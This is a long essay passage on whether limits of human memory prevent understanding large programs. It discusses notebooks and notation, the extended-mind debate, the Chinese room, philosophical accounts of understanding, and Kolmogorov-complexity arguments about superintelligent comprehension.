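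Eighty years of 16-hour waking days come to 1.7 billion seconds. A person who took in 10 bits in every one of those seconds and never forgot anything would gain 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits from experience, or about 2 gigabytes. At 45 bits a second, the highest reading rate in Zheng and Meister's survey, the total would be about 9 gigabytes.

For comparison, the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, passed 40 million lines of source code in early 2025. That same year, the company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a language model that anyone can download. It has about a trillion weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and each takes up roughly one byte.

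| Quantity | Approximate size in gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Landauer's estimate of adult memory | 0.125 |
| Linux kernel source, compressed | 0.15 |
| Linux kernel source, as plain text | 1.5 |
| A lifetime at 10 bits a second | 2 |
| Weights of Kimi K2 | 1,000 |
| Zheng and Meister's upper bound from synapses | 50,000 |

The kernel's compressed size is the fairer one to use, because the typist's 10 bits a second also leaves out whatever a reader could have predicted. On that basis, someone could take in the entire kernel in just under six years of waking time if they did nothing else and remembered all of it, though Landauer's figure suggests they would forget some of it. Taking in Kimi K2's weights would require nearly 500 lifetimes.

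No one will ever memorize such a model, since even at 100 bits a second it would take nearly 50 lifetimes. If understanding a program requires taking in every bit of it, the tape-length argument already applies to software that anyone can download. But the 50 terabytes of synapses could hold the same weights fifty times over, so a defender of the argument who measures people by raw brain capacity would have to say that Kimi K2 is not too big.

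A person could hold a program in memory and still not understand it. A model with four billion weights of four bits each takes up 2 gigabytes, which is within the lifetime estimate. Someone who spent eighty years memorising those weights could recite them, but would still have to do the arithmetic to find out how the model would answer a question.

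## What paper and notation add

Universalists respond to the claim that a person has fixed memory by pointing out that the person can use a notebook. The amount of paper can grow with the task, so a limit on what someone can hold in their head need not limit what they can understand.

Greg Egan made this reply by comparing two of his own computers. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he said that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time. He suspected that minds are similar. Aliens with a billion-year head start might think faster and know more, but he believed that people with "enough patience, and a very large notebook" could understand whatever the aliens had to say. David Deutsch similarly argues that people can add to their speed and memory with machines.

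An Amiga 500 came with half a megabyte of memory, and its floppy disks held 880 kilobytes each. The memory of an iMac with two gigabytes would fill about 2,400 of them. The Amiga would run a program that imitates the iMac's processor one instruction at a time, and whenever an instruction needed a part of the iMac's memory that was on another disk, Egan would insert that disk. With any fixed number of disks, the Amiga is still a finite-memory machine, but Egan can always buy more disks without changing the Amiga.

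### How few rules are enough

The comparison works for people only if they have enough mental capacity to use the extra storage. Executing programs requires very little. In 1962, Marvin Minsky found a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table has at most 28 rules, one for each combination. *Universal Cellular Automata and Class 4* prints the whole table. A person can keep the rules on a card and remember only the current state and the symbol under the head, which takes five bits. Even smaller machines are universal if the tape starts with a repeating pattern on either side of the input instead of blanks. The smallest in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) have two states and four symbols, so they have at most eight rules.

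Minsky's machine imitates an even simpler device, a 2-tag system, which works on a row of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first symbol, adds the string specified by that symbol's rule to the end of the row, and deletes the first two symbols. Suppose the rules are that a adds bc, b adds a, and c adds aaa. Starting from aaa, the row becomes abc, then cbc, then caaa, then aaaaa. These rules turn any row of n a's, where n is at least 2, into a row of n/2 a's if n is even and (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd. Other 2-tag systems can do anything a Turing machine can, and a person working through one needs to look at only one symbol to choose the next step.

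For decades, the smallest universal machines seemed hopelessly slow. The method that John Cocke and Minsky used to make a 2-tag system imitate a Turing machine wrote the tape's contents in unary, like tally marks, which made the imitation exponentially slower than the original. Neary and Woods found a faster method, which they describe in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011). Small machines of Minsky's type can now imitate a run of t steps in on the order of t⁴ log² t steps, and some slightly larger machines need only t². Ignoring constant factors, imitating a million steps at the t² rate takes a trillion steps, which would take a person doing one step a second about 32,000 years.

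A person could use a rule book longer than the smallest possible one to imitate an ordinary processor, as the Amiga imitates the iMac, and take far fewer steps. The small machines matter because they remove one possible objection to the universalists, that some programs might need more machinery to run than a human head contains. Anyone who can reliably follow a few dozen rules, and has enough paper and time, can carry out any program.

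The blogger niplav (2024) agrees that a person with pen and paper could in principle execute any algorithm, but suggests that a tulip could too, if someone arranged its surroundings so precisely that it knocked over the right objects as it grew. People need far less arranging than a tulip, but if such simple things can execute any algorithm, being able to do so is weak evidence of being able to understand everything. Whether someone who executes a program on paper also understands it is a separate question.

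### What the page does in a multiplication

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, begin with someone working out 347 × 957. On paper, the calculation goes like this:

| Part of the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 347 × 7 | 2,429 |
| 347 × 50 | 17,350 |
| 347 × 900 | 312,300 |
| Sum | 332,079 |

People who multiply the two numbers in their heads have to remember both numbers, every partial result and the digit they are carrying. Even without the final zeros, the three partial results have 12 digits between them, well above the seven or so that most people can repeat after hearing them once. If they write all of this on paper, they only have to think about two digits and perhaps a carry at any moment.

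Paper also helps people keep track of a calculation. Adams and Aizawa point out that people can see which digits are tens and which are hundreds when the numbers are written one above the other, and can see from the written work how far they have got. Without that record, a person who could remember every digit might still lose track of which product came next.

Psychologists call this kind of help cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to change the information processing a task requires, so that the task takes less mental effort. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. Offloading can also save time. In the video game Tetris, players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's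 finding that turning a shape by 90 degrees took about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but only 300 with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players turned shapes on the screen to find out whether they would fit, as well as to carry out moves they had already decided on.

Offloading memory is risky because people tend to trust what they have stored. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* describes experiments in which researchers inserted items into information that participants had saved outside their heads. Participants rarely noticed, and often came to remember the inserted items as real. Someone whose calculation fills many notebooks relies on them in the same way, and may not notice if a page is wrong.

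### LXXIII times XXVII

Besides storing symbols and keeping one's place, writing can change how much a person does in a single step. *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (Zhang and Norman, 1993) gives the example of 73 × 27, which most people find easier than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same.

In our positional notation, where a digit's place determines whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds, multiplying 73 by 27 takes four single-digit products. The first two, 3 × 7 and 7 × 7, give 73 × 7 = 511. The other two, 3 × 2 and 7 × 2, give 146 tens, or 1,460. The total is 511 + 1,460 = 1,971.

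To multiply two Roman numerals, one can multiply each symbol of the first by each symbol of the second. LXXIII has six symbols and XXVII has five, so this takes 30 products, though each is very simple. Multiplying by X, for example, turns I into X, X into C (100) and L (50) into D (500).

| Multiply LXXIII by | Result |
|---|---|
| X | DCCXXX |
| X | DCCXXX |
| V | CCLLLVVV |
| I | LXXIII |
| I | LXXIII |

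The results contain 32 symbols: two Ds, six Cs, five Ls, ten Xs, three Vs and six Is. The last stage is to exchange them for larger ones, as a shopkeeper changes coins. Five Is make a V, two Vs make an X, five Xs make an L, and so on. After ten exchanges, what remains is MDCCCCLXXI, or 1,971. (The modern style of writing CM for 900 would shorten it to MCMLXXI.)

Zhang and Norman explained the difference by asking which parts of the work happen on the page. To multiply the 7 in 73 by the 2 in 27, a person has to do five things:

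1. Find the power of ten that each digit counts (tens and tens).
2. Combine the powers (tens times tens are hundreds).
3. Find the value of each digit (7 and 2).
4. Multiply the values (14).
5. Attach the combined power to the result (14 hundreds).

With positional numerals, the columns handle the first, second and last of these five, and people do only the other two in their heads. The ancient Greeks wrote 70 as the letter omicron and 20 as kappa. Neither letter has separate parts for the digit and the tens, so the Greeks had to do all five in their heads. Zhang and Norman (1995), in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, developed this into a general account of how the work of arithmetic is divided between external notations and internal knowledge.

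Positional notation is not easier in every respect, because it requires people to learn a multiplication table, with 36 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, while the Roman method needs only a few rules about symbols. Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, modeled both methods and found that Roman numerals require less mental work but more written steps. Evidence from real users is scarce. Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, note that nobody has direct evidence of how the Romans did basic arithmetic. They showed 204 adults an invented number system with three symbols, which was positional for half of them and additive, like Roman numerals, for the rest. Without being told the rules, both groups learned to tell which of two numbers was larger, even for numbers they had never seen, and the additive group did slightly better. An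 earlier experiment by Attila Krajcsi and Enikő Szabó, who did explain the rules, found that additive notation had an advantage for both adding and comparing numbers.

These experiments used short numbers and easy tasks, but the advantage of a compact notation increases as numbers grow, as it does for binary over unary.

Kenneth Iverson, who invented the programming language APL, made a broader case for notation in his Turing Award lecture, *Notation as a Tool of Thought* (Iverson, 1979). He quoted Alfred North Whitehead's remark that good notation relieves the brain of unnecessary work and so frees it for harder problems. Iverson listed several properties of good notation, including subordination of detail, which means hiding details while they don't matter, and suggestivity, which means that an expression for one problem suggests expressions for others. In APL, +/⍳100 adds the whole numbers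 from 1 to 100. ⍳100 is the list of numbers, and +/ puts a plus sign between them. A reader who knows this can guess that ×/⍳100 multiplies them.

A reader who has learned such an expression treats 99 additions as one operation, much as a chess master treats several pieces as one pattern. This is a stronger reply to the tape-length argument than the notebook alone, because notation affects how much people can think about at once, not only how much they can look up. But like chunking, it works only when the thing described has a pattern that the notation can express. There are fewer short texts than long ones, so no notation can give every long program a short description.

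### Otto's notebook

The second premise fails more directly if the notebook is part of the person's mind, and Clark and Chalmers argued that it can be. They imagined Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory and ready for use. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the information in it was ready for use in the same way.

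Their general principle is that if something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of the thinking. An obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They replied that we could equally describe Inga as believing only that the address is in her memory, and nobody thinks that description improves on the ordinary one. They did not count every written record, though. Otto's notebook has four features that they thought supported their case:

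- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted it at some point in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

They were less sure that the last is necessary.

Adams and Aizawa accepted the general principle but denied that notebooks satisfy it. They argued that ink on a page has meaning only because people agree on what the words mean, whereas a thought about a cat needs no such agreement. They also argued that human memory follows psychological laws that notebooks do not. For example, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and group items into chunks. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accused Andy Clark of confusing being connected to a mind with being part of one, and summed up his position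 in a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A nerve connects to a muscle and makes it contract, but the nerve is not part of the muscle.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark questioned whether everything in a mind must have meaning of its own. When we picture two overlapping circles to work out what two groups have in common, the overlap gets its meaning from convention, yet picturing it is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa answered that convention explains what circles on paper mean, but circles in the mind could get their meaning in another way. Clark also imagined Martians who store images of printed pages in their brains and read them when needed. He argued that we would count those images as part of the Martians' memory, although the words in them are as conventional as those in Otto's notebook. On psychological laws, he suspected that processes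 within the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from using a notebook. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, he attributed much of the dispute to miscommunication on both sides.

The charge that Clark confuses connection with membership seems to miss the original argument. Otto's notebook counts because its entries guide his actions as beliefs do, which a connected pencil does not. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, this helps universalists less than one might expect. Otto's notebook is small and familiar, and he accepted each entry before writing it down. Someone executing an enormous program would need a notebook with a huge number of intermediate results, most of which they wrote by following rules and could not find again quickly. That notebook would fail the test of easy access, and perhaps the test of past acceptance. Clark himself excluded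 an ordinary book in his home library.

Adams and Aizawa also give little support to the tape-length argument, because they agree that tools let people work around the limits of their brains. Someone who needs a pencil to multiply 347 by 957 can still multiply them, wherever we draw the boundary of the mind. Adams and Aizawa's point about chunking matters more. Copying a program into a notebook makes it available, but the person still has to learn to group its parts into units they can think about as wholes.

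### Limits that paper leaves in place

Physics limits the notebook too. *Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) estimates that all the matter within our cosmic horizon could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang, or on 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information as well. The estimate is based on energy, which limits how fast a physical system can change from one distinct state to another, and entropy, which limits how many states it can have. A program that marked every legal position on a standard Go board, as the first Rubik's Cube program marked every position of the cube, would need about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ bits, more than any notebook or computer could hold.

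The notebooks for existing software would fit on Earth. The trillion weights of Kimi K2, written as three-digit numbers with 3,000 characters to a page, would fill a billion pages, or two million volumes of 500 pages. They would be hard to use, because a larger store takes longer to search. Lloyd's calculation includes a limit on how fast information can get out of a store, which depends on how long light takes to cross it. A person walking between shelves has the same problem, and is much slower than light.

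Time is a much tighter limit than space. At one step a second, a person could complete only about 1.7 billion steps in a lifetime of waking hours, while an ordinary laptop can do that many in about a second. A reader commenting on Egan's interview wrote that being able to follow all of a great physicist's thoughts "given arbitrary amounts of time" means little to someone whose time is quite limited. In Turing's version, a written note tells the worker how to continue, so a different person can take over. A long enough succession of workers could finish any run that halts, but none of them would have carried out the whole program.

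Mistakes are also less of an obstacle in principle than in practice. Someone who makes one error in every thousand steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly. If the same person does every step three times and keeps the majority answer, the chance rises to at least 97%, provided the mistakes are independent. Longer runs need more repetitions per step to stay reliable, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. Repetition won't reveal a misunderstood rule, because the person will make the same mistake every time.

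All this assumes that the person can use the notebook, which takes skills such as reading, copying accurately and following a rule. Another of Egan's readers objected that by this reasoning earthworms should be able to understand us, since they have neurons too. Egan was speaking of beings that have mastered abstract reasoning, so the objection isn't quite fair to him, but it shows that the notebook adds memory only for those who have the skills to use it. Universalists therefore need a separate argument that people have all the skills that understanding requires.

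The last limit is that people can take in only a little from the page at a time. Clark and Chalmers thought this made no difference to what Otto believes, since a person whose own memory was slow to respond would still have beliefs, but it may matter a great deal for understanding. Harald Striepe, who also commented on the interview, argued that grasping complex relationships requires enough working memory to model several things at once, which is different from carrying out one step after another. The experiment by Halford and colleagues supports this, because people failed to make sense of five interacting factors even with all the data in front of them. If each factor has two values, there are 32 combinations, and anyone with a pencil can calculate the size of the five-way interaction by adding 16 of the results and subtracting the other 16. They would get the right number, possibly without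 understanding any better how the five factors work together.

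## Carrying out a program and understanding it

A person with enough paper can carry out any program, but the tape-length argument is about understanding programs. In their October 2002 exchange, Lee Corbin and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much the two differ. Corbin (2002), in *Universality of Human Intelligence*, suggested that most people become universally intelligent at around 14 or 16, when they learn to condense their earlier thinking into sentences and build on those. On this view, an ordinary person could eventually understand any theoretical result that vastly intelligent aliens understood. Corbin compared his conjecture to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can.

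Yudkowsky replied that a simple processor with endless memory is also universal in Turing's sense and can simulate a mind that understands something. But the processor itself has none of the patterns of thought that make up the understanding, and a person who does the processor's job on paper may have none of them either. For example, a person simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would change 1s and 0s that represent neurons, whose activity produces thoughts. The person could do this forever without learning that the digits represent neurons, let alone what the Chinese speaker is thinking.

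### The Chinese room

Yudkowsky was adapting a well-known thought experiment from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which responded to programs that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that the man did not eat it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. He follows the rules to match Chinese symbols by their shapes and hand other symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it understands no Chinese either.

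His target was "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises his reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Strong AI is therefore false.

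According to the most common objection, the systems reply, the man in the room understands no Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the entire system, but he still would not know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

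Some philosophers, including David Cole and Ned Block, replied that such a man would have two minds in one head. Cole suggested asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's, and his own beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, and his failure to understand them does not show whether that other mind does.

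Corbin and Yudkowsky used the case differently from Searle, who wanted to show that running the program produces no understanding at all. Yudkowsky thought that it could produce understanding, but that the understanding would be in the "gazillions of bits of paper" and nothing in the person's mind would mirror it. He rejected Searle's view that understanding depends on the biology of neurons, and argued that it depends on whether a mind contains an explicit state that expresses the pattern it is supposed to understand. Corbin agreed that the whole system understands Chinese but the human moving the paper around does not.

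The tape-length argument therefore does not depend on whether machines understand. It relies only on the second step of Searle's argument, which proponents of the systems reply accept. A few critics deny even this step and hold that the man might understand Chinese despite saying otherwise. Like someone who has memorised a language model's weights, the man who memorises everything has the whole program in his head and still does not understand it.

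### Who "we" are

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen accused Egan of equivocating when he said that "we" could understand advanced aliens with the help of a notebook. "We" normally means people, but here it has to mean people together with their notebooks. Branwen argued that even if someone spent billions of years emulating a superintelligence step by step, the Chinese room would do the understanding, not the human inside it.

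Rafal Smigrodzki, a participant in the 2002 exchange, openly changed the meaning of "we". He agreed with Yudkowsky about the limits of present-day people, but expected humans to rebuild their own brains. He thought humans could take credit for whatever their enhanced successors understood, because the successors would be carrying on a human wish to understand. Even if humans deserve that credit, this does not answer the tape-length argument, since the successors would understand more by having larger minds.

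Branwen's objection is convincing when the person only follows someone else's program, but weaker when the person writes the notebook. Corbin had in mind someone who studies a problem for a trillion years and summarises each result before going on to the next. Unlike the man in the room, this person would know what the final result and a huge number of the intermediate results mean, although answering a question about an old one might take another two million years with the notes. Corbin accepted that simulating something is different from understanding it, but he used the example of an imaginary mathematician to argue that such a person has done more than act as a Turing machine. This is plausible, because students who fill a notebook with their own worked problems usually learn something they would not learn by photocopying someone else's.

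Yudkowsky conceded that a person with endless notes can understand a subject of any size if it breaks down into a manageable number of human-sized ideas, and each of those breaks down in the same way. But he thought very few possible systems break down this way. A superintelligence might easily handle concepts that no person could form, even after simulating its every step.

Corbin asked what the superintelligence would have that the person lacked. If a concept is only a list of a few hundred items with no simpler structure, both have to look the items up, and the superintelligence is only faster. It is unclear why having the list in fast memory should count as understanding if having it in a filing cabinet does not.

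Speed is sometimes essential. Anders Sandberg mentioned playing football and making witty remarks at parties, where a good response is useless if it comes too late. In mathematics there is usually time to look things up, but a memorized list can still be more useful than one in the cabinet, because using a concept often means combining its parts in new ways. The people in Halford's experiment found this hard even with the data in front of them. For items that never need combining, though, Corbin seems to be right that the superintelligence's only advantage is speed.

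### What-if questions and short descriptions

People's sense of whether they understand something is unreliable. Corbin had a friend who got an A in calculus but did not believe he understood it, though they agreed that he understood it better than Corbin had at 15. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) mentions work on the opposite mistake by the psychologist Frank Keil, who argues that people often think they know how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. Several philosophers therefore define understanding by what a person can do.

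Stephen Grimm compares understanding a system to having a map of what depends on what. Suppose Z affects S, and S affects both R and X. Someone with this map can work out that changing Z will change R, and that changing R will not affect X. Grimm calls such maps "mobile", because a person can give any part a new value and follow the consequences.

Alison Hills has a similar account, which she calls cognitive control. In one of her examples, a person believes, on someone else's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. To understand why it is right, the person must also be able to reason with that connection, for example by working out what would follow if the money never reached anyone in need. On both accounts, people who understand something can answer what-if questions about it.

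Sullivan objects in *Understanding* that ordinary knowledge requires the same kind of abilities. For instance, a person knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green. If Sullivan is right, understanding is not a special kind of know-how, but what-if questions can still reveal whether someone understands. With programs, however, a person can answer any what-if question by changing the input and running the program again. The man in the room could find out this way how his answers would differ if the story were different. A useful test must therefore ask whether the person can answer without running the program.

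*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) proposes a different account, in which one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate but shorter description. For example, almost nobody remembers the first 50 Fibonacci numbers, which have 275 digits in total, but anyone can produce them if they know that the first two are both 1 and that each later number is the sum of the two before it. Wilkenfeld measures the length of a description by adding the length of the general rule to the length of any details that the rule leaves out. Which information is useful depends on the context. Knowing the typefaces in a logic textbook, for instance, does not help anyone understand logic.

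One objection is that some compression has nothing to do with understanding. Software can shrink the file that contains a program, and the shrunken file is harder to read than the original. Wilkenfeld replied that compression counts only if people can use it to reconstruct the information, and that people could hardly ever store a proof or a program as a computer does. This answers the objection by tying understanding to human minds. He also concluded that because understanding is a state of someone's mind, it must be simple enough to fit there, however complicated its subject. This conclusion resembles the third premise of the tape-length argument.

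The two accounts are compatible, since a map of what depends on what can also be a short description. *Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell, 2023) combines them by treating what people grasp when they understand something as a graph (a network of connections) that can be compressed.

### Sorting without knowing it

Suppose that a worker receives a row of cards with shapes on them, a table that lists which pairs of shapes to swap, and these instructions:

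1. Look up the two leftmost cards in the table, and swap them if their pair is listed.
2. Move one place to the right and do the same with the next two cards, and so on to the end of the row.
3. If you swapped any cards on this pass, start again from the left. Otherwise, stop.

Whoever wrote the table had an order in mind: triangle, circle, square, diamond. The table lists every pair that is in the wrong order, but the worker does not know this.

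| Pass | Swaps | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | ◇ ○ □ △ |
| 1 | 3 | ○ □ △ ◇ |
| 2 | 1 | ○ △ □ ◇ |
| 3 | 1 | △ ○ □ ◇ |
| 4 | 0 | △ ○ □ ◇ |

The worker has carried out a sorting program without knowing that it sorts. Turing described this situation in 1948, when he wrote a chess program for a person to follow with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this person need not know that the symbols are chess moves.

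The worker can answer what-if questions only by running the program again. For example, if the cards had started in a different order, they would have finished in the same one. If the row had contained a second circle, the two circles would have ended up side by side. If the table had listed exactly the opposite pairs, the final row would have been reversed. A programmer who knows that the program sorts can give all three answers immediately, without ever having run it. In Wilkenfeld's terms, the programmer has a very short description that generates the result for any of the 3,628,800 possible starting rows of ten different cards.

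The worker does understand what each instruction requires and which swap comes next. After sorting a few rows, the worker might also notice that the triangle always ends up on the left, and guess the rest. Corbin was relying on this kind of learning. But the instructions don't include noticing the pattern, and the cards end up in order whether or not anyone notices it. Noticing a pattern is also far easier when sorting four cards than when simulating a brain one digit at a time.

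The programmer's understanding can be shallow too. Someone who has only heard that the program sorts cannot say what would happen if the worker always stopped after one pass, because that depends on how the program works. On each pass, once the worker reaches the card that belongs last, every comparison moves that card one place to the right, so it finishes at the end of the row. After one pass, only that card is sure to be in its proper place.

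A programmer who knows a little more can also explain why the program always succeeds. Each swap puts one pair of cards in the right order and, because the two cards are neighbours, leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. Four cards make six pairs, so there can be at most six swaps before the program stops. When a pass makes no swaps, every card is in the right order with its neighbour, so the whole row is in order. The same explanation covers a million cards, which could require almost 500 billion swaps. The programmer can predict, explain and change what the program does without carrying out any of those swaps.

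### Following every line

Some proofs are so long that a reader can check every line and still not know why the theorem is true. Corbin counted this as understanding. He argued that a mathematician has understood a complicated proof if, at some point while studying it, they could have dealt with any question about it, though afterwards they may have only a note that they verified the calculations. In the same way, he wrote, a child who multiplies 56,144 by 983 and gets 55,189,552 has only checked that each step follows the method.

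Sandberg found this too weak and compared it to knowing where something is written down without knowing its contents. When he understood something, he could usually draw conclusions from it and use it.

Both philosophical accounts favour Sandberg. The 12 comparisons in the worker's four passes together prove that this row ends up in order. Someone could check all 12 and be certain of the result without knowing whether the program would sort another row. Similarly, a reader who has checked a long proof has good reason to believe the theorem, but may have to go back through the proof line by line to find out whether the theorem would still hold under a weaker assumption.

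A reader who knows a program's lines by heart may still not understand it. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a long proof in logic so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the strategy of such a proof and the rules of the system, and can reconstruct the rest.

Checking each line of a proof is still worthwhile. Hills counts the ability to follow an explanation as part of understanding, along with the abilities to construct and modify one. This matters for universalists, because a person who can keep only a few lines in mind can follow a proof of any length. With enough paper, people could learn that some alien theorem is true. To understand why, they would also need a strategy or summary they could keep in mind.

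### A stadium of students

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells *The Game*, a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each student does a little arithmetic on binary numbers from one neighbour and passes the results to another. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

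Mickevich's main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. The philosopher Jack Copeland, discussing a similar case, objected that a whole can understand something even if none of its parts does. The physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that a crowd's work could produce an understanding that did not affect the consciousness of anyone in the crowd.

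Whoever is right about the stadium as a whole, the students do not understand the translation program. Each could answer questions about their own arithmetic, but none knows how the arithmetic produces a translation. Sharing what they know would not help much, because each could contribute only a rule about numbers.

When each member of a team understands one part of the program, sharing what they know can be enough for the team to understand it. Suppose one member understands how the program looks up words and another how it chooses their endings. A user asks what would happen if the dictionary gave the wrong gender for a noun. The first member knows how the dictionary passes the gender on, and the second knows which adjectives would then get the wrong endings. Together they can answer without running the program, though neither could alone.

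The team could also write a summary of what each part receives and produces. Someone who uses a sorting program as part of a larger one usually needs to know only that the list comes out in order. With these summaries, one member could answer many questions about the whole program while knowing only one part in detail. Questions about interactions among many parts are harder because someone must combine what several people know, a problem that real programming teams face every day.

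It seems reasonable to say that such a team understands the program, as long as this means that its members can together answer the questions. Wilkenfeld allows that institutions might understand things in a way that derives from their members' understanding. Anyone making the tape-length argument therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to one person or to a group, which also has a limit, though a higher one.

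### What has to be in the head

According to the third premise, understanding a program requires holding it, or something about as large, in memory. People do need to have something in mind. The programmer has a short description of what the program does, the logician has a strategy, and each team member has an account of one part. The stadium students and the man in the Chinese room follow their rules correctly but have no such account of what the rules achieve.

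But the programmer does not need to hold the program in mind, let alone a record of everything it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Greco's distinction between the thing a person understands and the representation through which they understand it. A map of Midtown Manhattan can show how the streets are connected, and it is much smaller than Midtown. A representation of a program can also be much smaller than the program, because it can leave out whatever does not matter to the questions people want to answer.

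People can also leave many of the details on paper or in a computer. Wilkenfeld points out that we would still say a scientist understands a phenomenon if her computer froze while modelling it. She knows what kind of result the theory predicts and how to use the computer to get exact figures, and she remembers what earlier calculations showed. Someone who knows only which button to press understands very little. If Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, a familiar notebook might even hold part of the understanding itself.

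A more defensible premise is that to understand a program, a person must have in mind a representation that lets them answer the relevant questions about it without simply running it. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't limit the size of the programs a person can understand. To reach its conclusion, the tape-length argument must also show that for some programs, every representation good enough to answer those questions is too large for a human mind.

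## How large an explanation has to be

In a 2002 proof sketch, Yudkowsky tries to show that some programs have no representation small enough for a human mind, because even the shortest program that describes them is too large for a brain to store. The mathematics is simple and correct, but it is less clear that it applies to any program people have a reason to understand.

### Counting short descriptions

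The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, however much time and memory that program uses. A million 1s in a row have a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Switching to another programming language adds at most the length of an interpreter for the first language, because the interpreter can run the original program.

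Things that look complicated can have a low Kolmogorov complexity. In a later essay, *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagined a program that simulates the whole universe from the laws of physics, and guessed that it was 500 bits long. A program that printed only the Earth would be much longer, because it would also have to specify where in the universe the Earth is. Yudkowsky also described a program that simulates evolution through 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, its Kolmogorov complexity cannot exceed the length of that program.

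Most strings of bits, however, have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one by more than c bits, we need a program with fewer than n − c bits. One program has no bits, two have one bit, four have two bits, and so on, for a total of 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs. Each produces at most one string, so programs this short exist for fewer than one string in 2ᶜ. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten bits but only 127 programs of six bits or fewer, so fewer than one string in eight can be shortened by more than three bits.

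The highest estimate of the brain's capacity in Zheng and Meister's survey was 50 terabytes. A file of coin tosses 100 bits longer than that has less than one chance in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, of having a description shorter than 50 terabytes. So some patterns are certainly too large for any brain, and nearly all sufficiently long ones are.

### What a larger mind might understand

Corbin based his reply on the observation that a random file does not seem to contain anything to understand. He imagined an interview with his mathematician after the trillion years of study. The mathematician knows when X implies Y under a huge variety of conditions, though the full definition of X is too long to give without notes. A superintelligence had reached the same result in 2061. When the interviewer asks whether superintelligences also know things that no human could state, the mathematician says that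 they don't really understand those things either.

One of the mathematician's examples is the weather on an Earth-like planet, which a superintelligent friend predicts almost instantly by simulating it. Another is the chess ending of king, rook and bishop against king and two knights. A computer can play this ending perfectly by working backwards from every checkmate and storing the best move for each position, but the resulting table doesn't include the reasons for the moves.

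Corbin seems to be right about coin tosses. A larger brain could store a longer random file, but its owner would have no shorter description to reason with. People can still understand some incompressible things. The shortest program for any object is itself almost incompressible, since anyone who could shorten it much would have an even shorter program for the object. People understand the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers, and that rule is about as short as it can be. An incompressible description can be useful if it is small enough for the mind using it, and some minds can handle larger descriptions than others.

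Yudkowsky answered Corbin with a case that depends on this difference. In it, X and Y are far smaller than the system they describe but still too large for a human brain to represent. A superintelligence could easily take them apart and recombine them. It might find it useful to single out a million such regularities from 300! possible ones (300! has 615 digits). Yudkowsky predicted that a person who simulated the superintelligence on paper would not recognise even one of the million. He also bet that the chess ending does have regularities, and that people could understand some but not all of them if an AI explained them.

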